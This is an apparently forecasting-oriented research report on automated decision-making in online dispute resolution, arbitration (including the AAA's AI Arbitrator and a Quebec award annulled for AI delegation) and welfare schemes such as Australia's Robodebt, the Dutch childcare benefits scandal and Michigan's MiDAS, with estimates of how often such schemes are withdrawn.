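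eBay went furthest with buyers who win an auction and don't pay. The seller reports the buyer, who has seven days to respond. The seller can then end the discussion and give the buyer a strike, and too many strikes in a short time suspend the account automatically. No eBay employee takes part unless the buyer appeals, and even then the software grants every first appeal, which buyers don't know. Since 98% of appeals are first appeals, only a few thousand a year out of millions of cases reach a person. eBay automated appeals by forgiving everyone once, and a small claims court can't copy that, because forgiving the tenant would cost the landlord €900.

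eBay paid for all this because few people will spend $50 to resolve a $50 dispute. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, compared what buyers spent in the three months before and after a given month. Spending rose to 108% of its earlier level among buyers who filed no dispute and to 114% among those who filed one. Buyers who lost also increased their spending by more than those who never filed. Only buyers whose cases dragged on beyond six weeks, under 1% of accounts, did worse. Rule called this a backward-looking A/B test, but nobody assigned disputes at random, and people who bother to complain may be the ones who planned to keep shopping there. It still gave eBay a commercial reason to be fast, which courts lack.

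### Where the 60 million comes from

Writers on online courts often mention that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year. The figure dates back to at least 1 November 2010, when Rule, still at eBay, showed it on a slide in Washington (Rule 2010, in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*). He repeated it in the article on buyers' spending and again in 2017, citing a 2015 BBC story about eBay-style courts in a footnote. So a figure that looks current is at least 16 years old and came from eBay.

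The 60 million figure also fits badly with the 2017 article's estimate that about 1% of purchases cause a problem. Together they imply six billion purchases a year. With annual sales of about $80 billion, the average purchase would be about $13, which seems low for a site that also sells cars. The 60 million may include disputes over PayPal payments made elsewhere, or the 1% may leave out unpaid items. Rule's comparison with the US courts is also incomplete, because the figure in his footnote covers only the 294,336 civil cases in federal district courts and omits the state courts, which hear most American lawsuits.

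According to the same slide, software resolved 90% of disputes entirely, or 54 million cases, but most disputes ended amicably, which means the buyer and seller settled more than 30 million of them. The remaining disputes include those that eBay's staff handled and those in which the other side never replied, so software decided fewer than 30 million contested disputes, and probably far fewer.

### Platforms that couldn't copy eBay

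Chinese marketplaces have handled large volumes of disputes partly by having customers decide them. Since 2012, Alibaba's marketplace Taobao has let panels of volunteer users read both sides' evidence and vote on some disputes. Several Chinese platforms also adopted rules that let some buyers get a refund and keep the goods, but they began dropping those rules in 2025 after sellers complained. Marketplaces can change their rules within weeks, so their current practices are weak evidence of how they will handle disputes in 2030.

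From January 2016 the EU required online sellers to link to its new platform for resolving shoppers' disputes across the union, a step that Rule welcomed, according to EcommerceBytes' *Dispute resolution*. The platform forwarded each complaint to the trader and, if the trader agreed, to an approved dispute body. By the EU's account, traders agreed in only about 2% of complaints, or roughly 200 cases a year, and it closed the platform in July 2025. The platform held no money and had no influence over sellers' ratings, so traders lost nothing by ignoring it. This failure belongs in the same reference class as eBay.

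Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a user whose post is removed can complain to the platform and then go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years, or about 226,000 a day, and won about 30% of the time. The Act doesn't let platforms decide these complaints solely by automated means, but at that volume human involvement may be minimal.

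The independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases in the same period, or one for every 90,000 complaints. That count may be too low. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) notes that the bodies started at different times and report on different periods. But even ten times as many cases would be only one for every 9,000 complaints.

One likely reason is that the bodies' decisions are not binding, as Ireland's media regulator noted when it certified a second Irish body in June 2026 (Coimisiún na Meán's *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026)). The bodies also depend on the platforms for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, reports that in the vast majority of account suspensions the platform can't or won't supply the content needed to review the decision. None of these rulings could settle the platform question,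 which requires awards that a court could enforce.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, has administered more than eight million cases since 1926. This is about 80,000 a year on average, so the AAA should easily meet the question's minimum size. On 3 November 2025 it opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025)). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the tool was trained on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 of the AAA's construction cases, and experts labelled further examples to refine it.

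Say a subcontractor claims that a builder owes $60,000 for extra concrete. Both agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI tool and upload their arguments and documents. The software summarises each side's case, and each side checks and corrects its summary. The software then analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who edits the analysis and gives feedback. It then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The association's page for the tool, *AI Arbitrator*, stresses that a person always decides.

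This counts as a drafted decision on the ladder of automation. Unlike Shenzhen's system, the software proposes the result before a person has decided. The parties never see the issue analysis or the draft award, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

The published savings are projections or test results, not outcomes of real cases. Before the launch, the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack, projected 30% to 50% lower costs and 25% to 30% less time (LawNext, 2025). The AAA's page now gives 35% to 45% and 20% to 25%, and describes some of this as "early results". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The early results must therefore come from testing. The AAA has also said that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%, which is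 about twice the time saving its page gives.

The AAA planned to expand the tool next to disputes between health insurers and the hospitals or doctors who bill them. In March 2026 it still expected to expand later in the year (American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026)). As of early December, there is no public sign that it has opened the tool to insurance cases or that an arbitrator has issued a first award with it. Arbitration is confidential, but the AAA would probably have announced either step, since it announces the prizes the tool wins.

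The project has also lost its best-known advocate. According to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*, McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, was due to step down on 2 October, and an interim leader was to take over. She was joining the legal AI company Clio to run its judiciary business, and her work there may do more to advance software in courts than in arbitration.

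### When a court reviews the award

In April 2026 a Canadian court annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. According to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, a clinic had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public healthcare institution in Quebec for services provided between 2019 and 2022, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the clinic had missed a deadline. AI had invented every legal citation in the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind.

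The court annulled the award because the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to software. Gowling WLG, a Canadian law firm, explains that the clinic also argued that the award broke public policy, but the court rejected that argument. It held that an arbitrator's legal error was no ground for annulment and that the contract's 90-day notice period was valid in any case. The award was probably right on the deadline, so a more accurate model would not have saved it. Greater accuracy might have hidden the delegation, though, since the fake citations were what exposed it.

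Under the court's ruling, awards can survive if AI played only a minimal or secondary part, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

American courts have not yet ruled on whether arbitrators may use AI to decide disputes. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute and of combining claims without consent. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on either accusation, because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than $75,000 (Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026)). The low-value disputes most suited to automation will often fall below that threshold, so state courts may have to decide the issue.

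Federal arbitration law lets courts overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. That makes an AI-drafted award less likely to be overturned in the United States than in Quebec. But Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University says it is questionable whether an award that no person signed can be enforced.

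California's SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI and makes them fully responsible for the award even when AI assisted them, according to GovBuddy's summary, *SB 574*. The AAA opposed the bill. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, wrote that an earlier version, which barred delegating "any part" of the decision-making process, would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable". Whether the AAA's tool complies with the final law probably depends on how independently its arbitrators decide. Horton thinks a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law, so a court may still limit SB 574. Before the bill passed, Bloomberg Government wrote that other states would probably follow.

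### Consent, enforcement and demand

The obvious reason the AI Arbitrator went unused in its first months is that both sides must consent, and the side that gains from delay can refuse, as in the consent-based courts Vos describes. Or construction firms may simply not want the product. The AAA's Resolution Simulator, announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), offers a way to tell, because it gives one party a non-binding simulated decision without involving the other. If firms buy many simulations but still don't use the AI Arbitrator, consent is the obstacle, and if they buy neither, the obstacle is a lack of demand. Surveys are less useful here. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more, but people who trust a tool are also more likely to use it.

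Companies can get around the consent problem by writing AI arbitration into their standard contracts before any dispute arises. The insurance plan matters because a health insurer and a hospital group with thousands of billing disputes could agree once to send them all to the tool, which would make 1,000 awards a year easy to reach.

Those awards would still carry an arbitrator's signature, mainly because courts might refuse to enforce them without it. In 2018 China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts not to enforce awards that arbitration bodies had issued before any dispute existed, a practice that had spread with online lending. Lenders had been getting awards very quickly this way, but the awards became worthless once courts refused to enforce them. An arbitration body that drops the human signature risks the same outcome to save perhaps an hour or two of an arbitrator's time per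 case.

A reasonable starting estimate for the platform question is about 4%. That assumes a 15% chance that a large arbitration body stops requiring a signature in contested cases soon enough to matter and, if one does, a 25% chance that it reports 1,000 such awards in a single year by 2030. A start-up offering machine-only arbitration wouldn't count, because the question requires a body that handled 1,000 cases in 2025. If an American appeals court enforced an unsigned award, that would justify raising the estimate sharply, since it would remove the main reason for the signature.

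## Work out why Robodebt and the Dutch benefits checks failed

The Swedish parental benefit system leaves every refusal to an official, whereas Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, let software demand money from benefit recipients unless they could show the demand was wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, it unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people. In roughly the same years, the Dutch tax office pursued parents over supposed childcare benefit fraud and drove tens of thousands of families into debt. Software had very different roles in the two scandals, though critics of automated decisions often mention them together.

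### How averaging created a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers reported to the tax office only a total for a period, which could be the whole financial year. The Robodebt software spread that total evenly over the period and compared the result with the income the person had declared, as Beach (2026) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving the latest compensation.

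Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job and receives benefits from January to June. She correctly declares no income for her 13 fortnights on benefits. If her employer reported that she worked the whole financial year, the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

Suppose, in round figures, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have qualified for only A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

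If the employer had instead reported the job as running from July to December, the software would have calculated her income as A$2,000 a fortnight before she claimed benefit and nothing afterwards, so she would have had no debt. Averaging does little harm to people with steady jobs or accurately reported dates, but it works badly for people who move in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method for the public inquiry, noted on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

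Better software could not have fixed this, because a yearly total does not reveal how much someone earned in each fortnight.

### Recipients had to disprove the debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, had compared its records with tax data for years. Each year it reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

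In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on what had changed. According to the overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department began treating the tax figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. Recipients had to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system averaged their income and raised a debt.

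An Estonian payment order at least starts with a creditor who asserts a specific debt, whereas Robodebt's software produced the debt itself from a number that did not measure the quantity the law required. Robodebt's decisions were fully automated and rule-based.

Many people were unlikely to reply. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department also wrote to old addresses and unused online accounts, and officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department had evidence that most cases would end in averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

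Volume made this worse. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

### Five years of warnings

The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, learned in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing saying the plan would need a change in the law. By early March the draft Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

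The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal position had reversed. Morrison rejected the finding. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six people referred by the royal commission engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that one of the two, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services while preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission.

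By December 2016 the media were reporting many wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 he concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and ministers quoted his report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. According to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, the second official found corrupt, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry. A forecaster who treated the Ombudsman's report as independent confirmation would have been relying partly on the department's own account.

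People also won cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where members repeatedly set debts aside because an average does not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department complied in each case, usually by looking for other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level but didn't. First-level decisions were unpublished, so the next person with the same problem couldn't cite them.

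In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. Two recipients later took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first, in early 2019, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule. The second case ended differently because in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income alone could not support a debt. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based only on averaged income. Eight days later the court made a declaration to the same effect, with the government's consent.

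A warning's effect depended less on whether it was correct than on whether it could bind the government in every case. The tribunal reached the correct answer years before the Federal Court did, but each of its rulings applied to only one person.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and criticised the oversight bodies that had failed to stop it. Among other things, it recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, a body with the power to audit them, and publication of important first-level rulings on benefits. The government accepted the first two but still listed both as ongoing in November 2024 (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update*, 2024).

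### The number of people and the cost

Sources disagree on how many people Robodebt affected. Beach gives 433,000 people and at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful claims, of which the government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, gives 794,000 debts and 526,000 people in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). The larger count probably includes debts based on income details that recipients supplied, which the court does not treat as unlawful.

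When officials recalculated the debts with better evidence, they found that some of the 433,000 people had been overpaid and owed at least as much as the government had collected from them. The claims were still unlawful, because the government had no proper evidence when it made them.

The government refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. It settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021, but former recipients challenged that settlement because of documents the royal commission had uncovered. The court set it aside and approved a new one on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more: A$475 million for victims, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

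The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Most people from whom the government collected money on an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving harm. Others can get A$1,000 if they show a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring more. In June the court expected all individual payments to be finished by the end of July 2028. By October Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, expected them only to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

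The government's real loss from Robodebt was roughly the A$660 million in its two settlements, plus the cost of running and investigating the scheme. The New Daily puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the settlements and the refunded and cancelled debts (A$1.751 billion in the commission's count). The government had no right to the debt money, so giving it up was not a loss. In the 2015 budget, the government had expected the wider package, most of it Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

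### All or nothing in the Netherlands

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay nurseries and childminders, and the rate depends on their income. The tax office pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the difference after the year ends. Many parents therefore have to repay some of it, so the size of the repayment is the important question.

Suppose childcare costs a mother €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 90%, or €13,500. She should pay the remaining €1,500 herself but has receipts for only €1,000. A proportionate rule would count €14,500 in costs, allow her €13,050 and ask for €450 back. The Dutch tax office held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit, so she would have to repay all €13,500, thirty times as much. It also denied normal repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

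The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for these disputes, upheld this reading for years, and lower courts mostly followed it. So a parent could appeal to a human judge and still lose. On 23 October 2019 the Council changed its interpretation and held that the tax office could set a smaller repayment. It later acknowledged that it should have done so sooner.

### The fraud team and the risk model

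In 2013 Dutch media reported that Bulgarian gangs were collecting benefits for people who had registered in the Netherlands only briefly. Politicians demanded tougher checks, and the tax office set up a team to investigate intermediaries, including childminding agencies. It treated an agency's customers as suspects too. In the best-known case, in 2014, officials stopped the benefits of hundreds of customers of an Eindhoven agency without first assessing each family. They assumed that about 80% of the parents in such investigations were cheating.

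From 2013, a separate risk model, trained by machine learning on past applications, scored benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong. Officials examined the ones with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials saw that a file was high-risk but not why. Because an official decided what to do next, the model was only decision support.

Critics have good reason to object to the model, even though it only selected people for checks. It made foreign citizens more likely to be checked for reasons they couldn't discover, and under the all-or-nothing rule any check could be ruinous. But the Eindhoven case shows that officials could do the same kind of harm without the model. It isn't clear how many of the parents later compensated had been selected by it.

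The Dutch data protection authority issued two fines. The first, €2.75 million in December 2021, was for keeping records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality and for using nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. The second, €3.7 million in April 2022, was for a blacklist of about 270,000 people suspected of fraud. The fines total €6.45 million, less than 0.4% of the compensation paid by the end of 2025.

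In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, only two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won that election and led a new government of the same four parties.

### Compensation in 2026

Officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, in February 2026. Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, the government put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total paid at just over €1.7 billion. These figures imply about 42,000 recognised parents. About 60% received the minimum, so the rest averaged about €56,000.

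Many parents also claim for further damage, such as a lost home or business. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, reports more than 20,000 such claims and forecasts about 26,000. The government wants to pay everyone by the end of 2027. The ministry is moving claimants to two faster routes because it says the original committee would have needed another ten to twenty years. One of these routes, MijnHerstel, had produced only about 75 signed settlements after half a year, so the 2027 target looks optimistic.

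The number of victims is also in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly, because the tax office had written to them before stopping their benefit. The ministry rejects this, arguing that the mailing records show that a letter went out but not whether or how the parent responded. It refuses to reassess the cases, so the question will probably stay open. The figure of 42,000 parents therefore counts people compensated under generous rules, and should not be used as an error rate for the tax office's decisions.

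### From launch to end

The dates for the Dutch case run from the year the fraud team and the risk model began to when the Council of State dropped the all-or-nothing rule.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 | 2013 |
| First known legal warning inside government | November 2014 | March 2017 |
| First prominent public warning | December 2016 | August 2017 |
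| End | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| Start to public warning | 17 months | About 4 years |
| Public warning to end | 35 months | 26 months |
| Start to end | 52 months | About 6 years |

The internal Dutch warning was a memo by Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office. She advised that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation and signed the July 2026 letter. The public warning was a report by the national ombudsman on 232 families, though a lawyer for the Eindhoven parents had been fighting the tax office since 2014.

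These figures depend on the dates chosen. Treating the government's resignation as the end of the Dutch scandal lengthens the delay after the ombudsman's report from 26 months to 41. Measuring Robodebt from its full online launch in September 2016 shortens the total to 38 months. But with any of these dates, both schemes continued for at least two years after a credible public warning.

Robodebt's problems became public much faster than the Dutch ones, within about three months of the full launch, because the department was contacting 20,000 people a week and the mistakes looked alike. The Dutch parents were fewer and dealt with the tax office one by one, and courts kept telling them that the law was against them. The Dutch ombudsman first counted 232 families, less than 1% of the number eventually compensated, because he was examining a single case rather than estimating the total. Early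 counts of victims will often be too low for the same reason.

### Which causes an outsider could have seen

| Cause | Country | When outsiders could see it | Software or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large savings budgeted before testing | Australia | May 2015 | Policy |
| Recipients had to disprove the debt | Australia | September 2016 | Policy, carried out by software |
| Yearly income used for a fortnightly test | Australia | December 2016 at the latest | Software design |
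| Officials hid legal advice | Australia | 2023, for the full account | Policy |
| Small errors led to full repayment | Netherlands | In court rulings, years before 2019 | Policy |
| Whole groups treated as suspects | Netherlands | August 2017 | Policy |
| Nationality in the risk score | Netherlands | July 2020 | Software design |

One way to separate the causes is to imagine each scheme without its software. If Dutch officials had picked files at random, fewer foreign citizens would have faced checks, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have had to repay the whole benefit. If the tax office had kept the model but used a proportionate repayment rule, the mother in the example would still have faced an unfair check, but her bill would have been €450. The repayment rule therefore caused most of the harm, though removing it would not have made the model's use of nationality lawful.

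Robodebt's harm is harder to divide between automation and human decisions. Officials could have unlawfully averaged incomes by hand, and they had sometimes used averaging before. But staff could review only about 20,000 files a year, and the promised savings depended on taking staff out of the process. The harm could not have reached the same scale without automation, even though people chose the method and defended it. Carney notes that researchers largely agree on the harm but differ over how much to blame the law, the bureaucracy or the technology.

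The most useful early sign for a forecaster would have been a mismatch between the facts the law requires and the facts in the data. In 2015, someone who knew that benefits depended on fortnightly earnings could have asked how a yearly tax figure would show them. By contrast, Sweden's automated parental benefit has lasted partly because registers hold most of the facts needed to decide claims.

A second sign was how much an error cost the person affected, which anyone could read about in published judgments in the Dutch case. A third was that the government had already counted the savings, which gave officials a reason to defend the scheme. These signs were visible without access to the software, but access was needed to find the nationality input in the Dutch system and Robodebt's faults in matching employers' names, which sometimes counted the same wages twice.

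Because of these delays, a lack of exposed failures by the end of 2030 would be weak evidence that schemes launched in 2027 or later were lawful. A flawed scheme launched in July 2027 that lasted as long as Robodebt would end in November 2031. But two cases are a small sample, and these are famous partly because they lasted so long, so a typical bad scheme probably ends sooner.

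## Estimate how often schemes are withdrawn and return

To estimate how likely the next scheme is to fail, a forecaster needs a withdrawal rate rather than two famous failures. The rate is the number of schemes that governments ended or suspended after putting them into use, divided by the total number of years that all comparable schemes ran. For example, ten schemes that run for five years each make 50 scheme-years, and one withdrawal among them is a rate of 2% a year. Researchers have counted withdrawals, but nobody has counted the scheme-years.

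### Sixty-one cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues listed 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched the press and government documents, mostly in 2020, which tends to find the more controversial cases.

Only 31 of the 61 cases count as withdrawals here, because they ended systems that public bodies were already using. Of the rest, 18 were bans, mostly on facial recognition, in places that may never have used it. Nine systems ended after a pilot and three during development. Even the 31 include software that only advised officials.

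Other researchers define abandonment differently. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) includes decisions never to build a system, if the reason was potential harm. Governments also drop projects that don't work. Tech Monitor reports that the UK government discontinued six AI prototypes for its welfare system, including one meant to speed up claims for a disability benefit. This is a reason to doubt that automated disability decisions will come soon, but the dropped prototypes shouldn't count toward a withdrawal rate.

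### The missing denominator

In every case study that Redden and colleagues dated, use of the system ended between 2015 and 2020. If all 31 withdrawals happened in those years, governments withdrew about five systems a year. That would be 1% a year if these countries had 500 systems in use, and 0.1% if they had 5,000. The figure of 5,000 is more plausible, since 13 Swedish agencies alone ran 112 automated processes in 2019.

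Government registers of algorithms leave out too much to show how often schemes are withdrawn and return. There are now enough registers for GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) to compare them, but in 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations and found only about 5% of them in the national register. In Australia, the information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

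A rate that uses a register as its denominator will therefore be too high, by a factor of about 20 in the Dutch case. A rate based on a survey of systems now running will be too low, because the survey leaves out schemes that have ended. If each Swedish process began in the middle of the decade it was introduced, the 110 with known dates had run for a total of about 1,400 scheme-years by the end of 2019. The auditors mentioned one that an agency had shut down, which gives a rate of 0.07% a year. If they missed nine others, the rate would be 0.7%.

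Withdrawal rates calculated only from schemes that ended are too high. The four fraud-detection systems that Redden and colleagues studied closely lasted between two and seven years, or 4.5 on average, which would suggest that more than a fifth of such schemes end each year. But all four were on the list because they ended, and including schemes that continued would lower the rate.

American red-light cameras are a better check because there are counts of the communities that used them. The number fell from about 540 in 2012 to roughly 340 in the early 2020s, a net decline of 4% to 5% a year.

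Reasonable working rates of withdrawal are 0.5% a year for routine rule-based processing and 3% a year for schemes that accuse people, score them for fraud or cut their payments. The 3% is a judgement, and anything from 1% to 5% would be defensible. It is lower than the camera figure because a city can probably drop its cameras more easily than a national agency can replace a benefits system. Over the four years from 2027 to 2030, a routine scheme would have about a 2% chance of withdrawal and a high-stakes scheme about 11%, or 4% to 19% if the annual rate is between 1% and 5%.

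### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud automatically. It compared claimants' declarations with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire with ten days to answer, often through an account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 had to repay it, plus a $4,000 penalty and interest. As in Robodebt, claimants had to prove their innocence.

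The agency later rechecked about 62,800 fraud findings from that period. The software alone made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The 93% error rate that people usually quote comes from an earlier, smaller recheck.

These percentages cover accusations of fraud, not all unemployment decisions, and some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid. The gap between 85% and 44% is some evidence that human involvement helps, although staff probably handled different kinds of case. Human involvement is still a poor safeguard when 44% of accusations are wrong.

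Michigan ended the automated findings after 22 months and kept the software for other work. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

### Sweden's fraud model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency suspended a model that had run for about 12 years. It scored parents who claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child, and a high enough score triggered an investigation. The model was decision support because its scores didn't settle claims.

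Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the agency switched the model off during an inspection that the data protection authority began in June 2025. The authority closed the case that November because the risk had gone. The journalists' group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had reported in November 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women, low earners, people with foreign backgrounds and people without degrees more often than others. The model lasted no more than a year after that report, compared with nearly three years for Robodebt.

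The agency said it had stopped using the model in order to check whether it complied with the EU's new AI law. It has no plans to bring the model back, because employers now report absences directly and the agency expects those data to be fairly accurate. Checking a parent's claim against an employer's record needs only a rule. With better data, the agency no longer needed machine learning, but it had no reason to automate less.

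Schemes aren't always withdrawn after their flaws are exposed. In February 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found "statistically significant" disparities in its fraud model. In 2025 civil rights groups were still criticising the department for spreading AI through the benefits system without explaining how.

### Schemes that return

Some suspensions are temporary. Australia's government suspended some of its most severe automated penalties for jobseekers because of faulty software and failures to follow social security policy. More than two years later, the penalties were due to resume in late October 2026, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026). The employment department promised IT changes and better staff training, but advocates said the government hadn't shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

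The table puts this case beside four others. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government data to flag people for possible fraud.

| Scheme | In use | What stopped it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS fraud findings, Michigan | 2013–2015 | Lawsuits and criticism | Staff decide fraud cases |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014–2020 | Court ruling | New data-pooling law in 2025 |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015–2019 | Court case | Refunds and compensation |
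| Sick-child benefit model, Sweden | 2013–2025 | Press and regulator | Employers' absence data |
| Jobseeker penalties, Australia | Until about 2024 | Faulty software | Return due in October 2026 |

Only one of the five was due to return in much the same form. Adding one to the returns and two to the cases, as with the traffic fines, gives a loose estimate of 2 in 7, or about 29%. The list was hand-picked, and little time has passed for the Swedish model to return. Estonia's payment orders for payday loans could become a sixth case, depending on the published law.

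### The aged care tool

Australia is a good test of whether a withdrawal slows later automation, because a royal commission examined Robodebt in detail and recommended general safeguards.

Suppose an 84-year-old man who already gets help at home has a fall and asks for more. An assessor visits and enters his answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets his funding level and, separately, his priority for home support. If it puts him on a lower level than before, the assessor can't change the result, even if she thinks it is clearly wrong. The tool is a rule-based system, according to an official audit, ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. It came into use in July 2024 and became mandatory in November 2025, when assessors also lost the power to override it.

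By July 2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Guide gives the results of 541 reviews: 132 changed the decision, 92 upheld it, 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. That isn't the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a case. The Weekly SOURCE (2026), a trade newsletter, reported a LinkedIn post by the manager of a home care provider, who said that assessors now rejected 37% of the provider's clients' requests for more care, compared with virtually none before November 2025.

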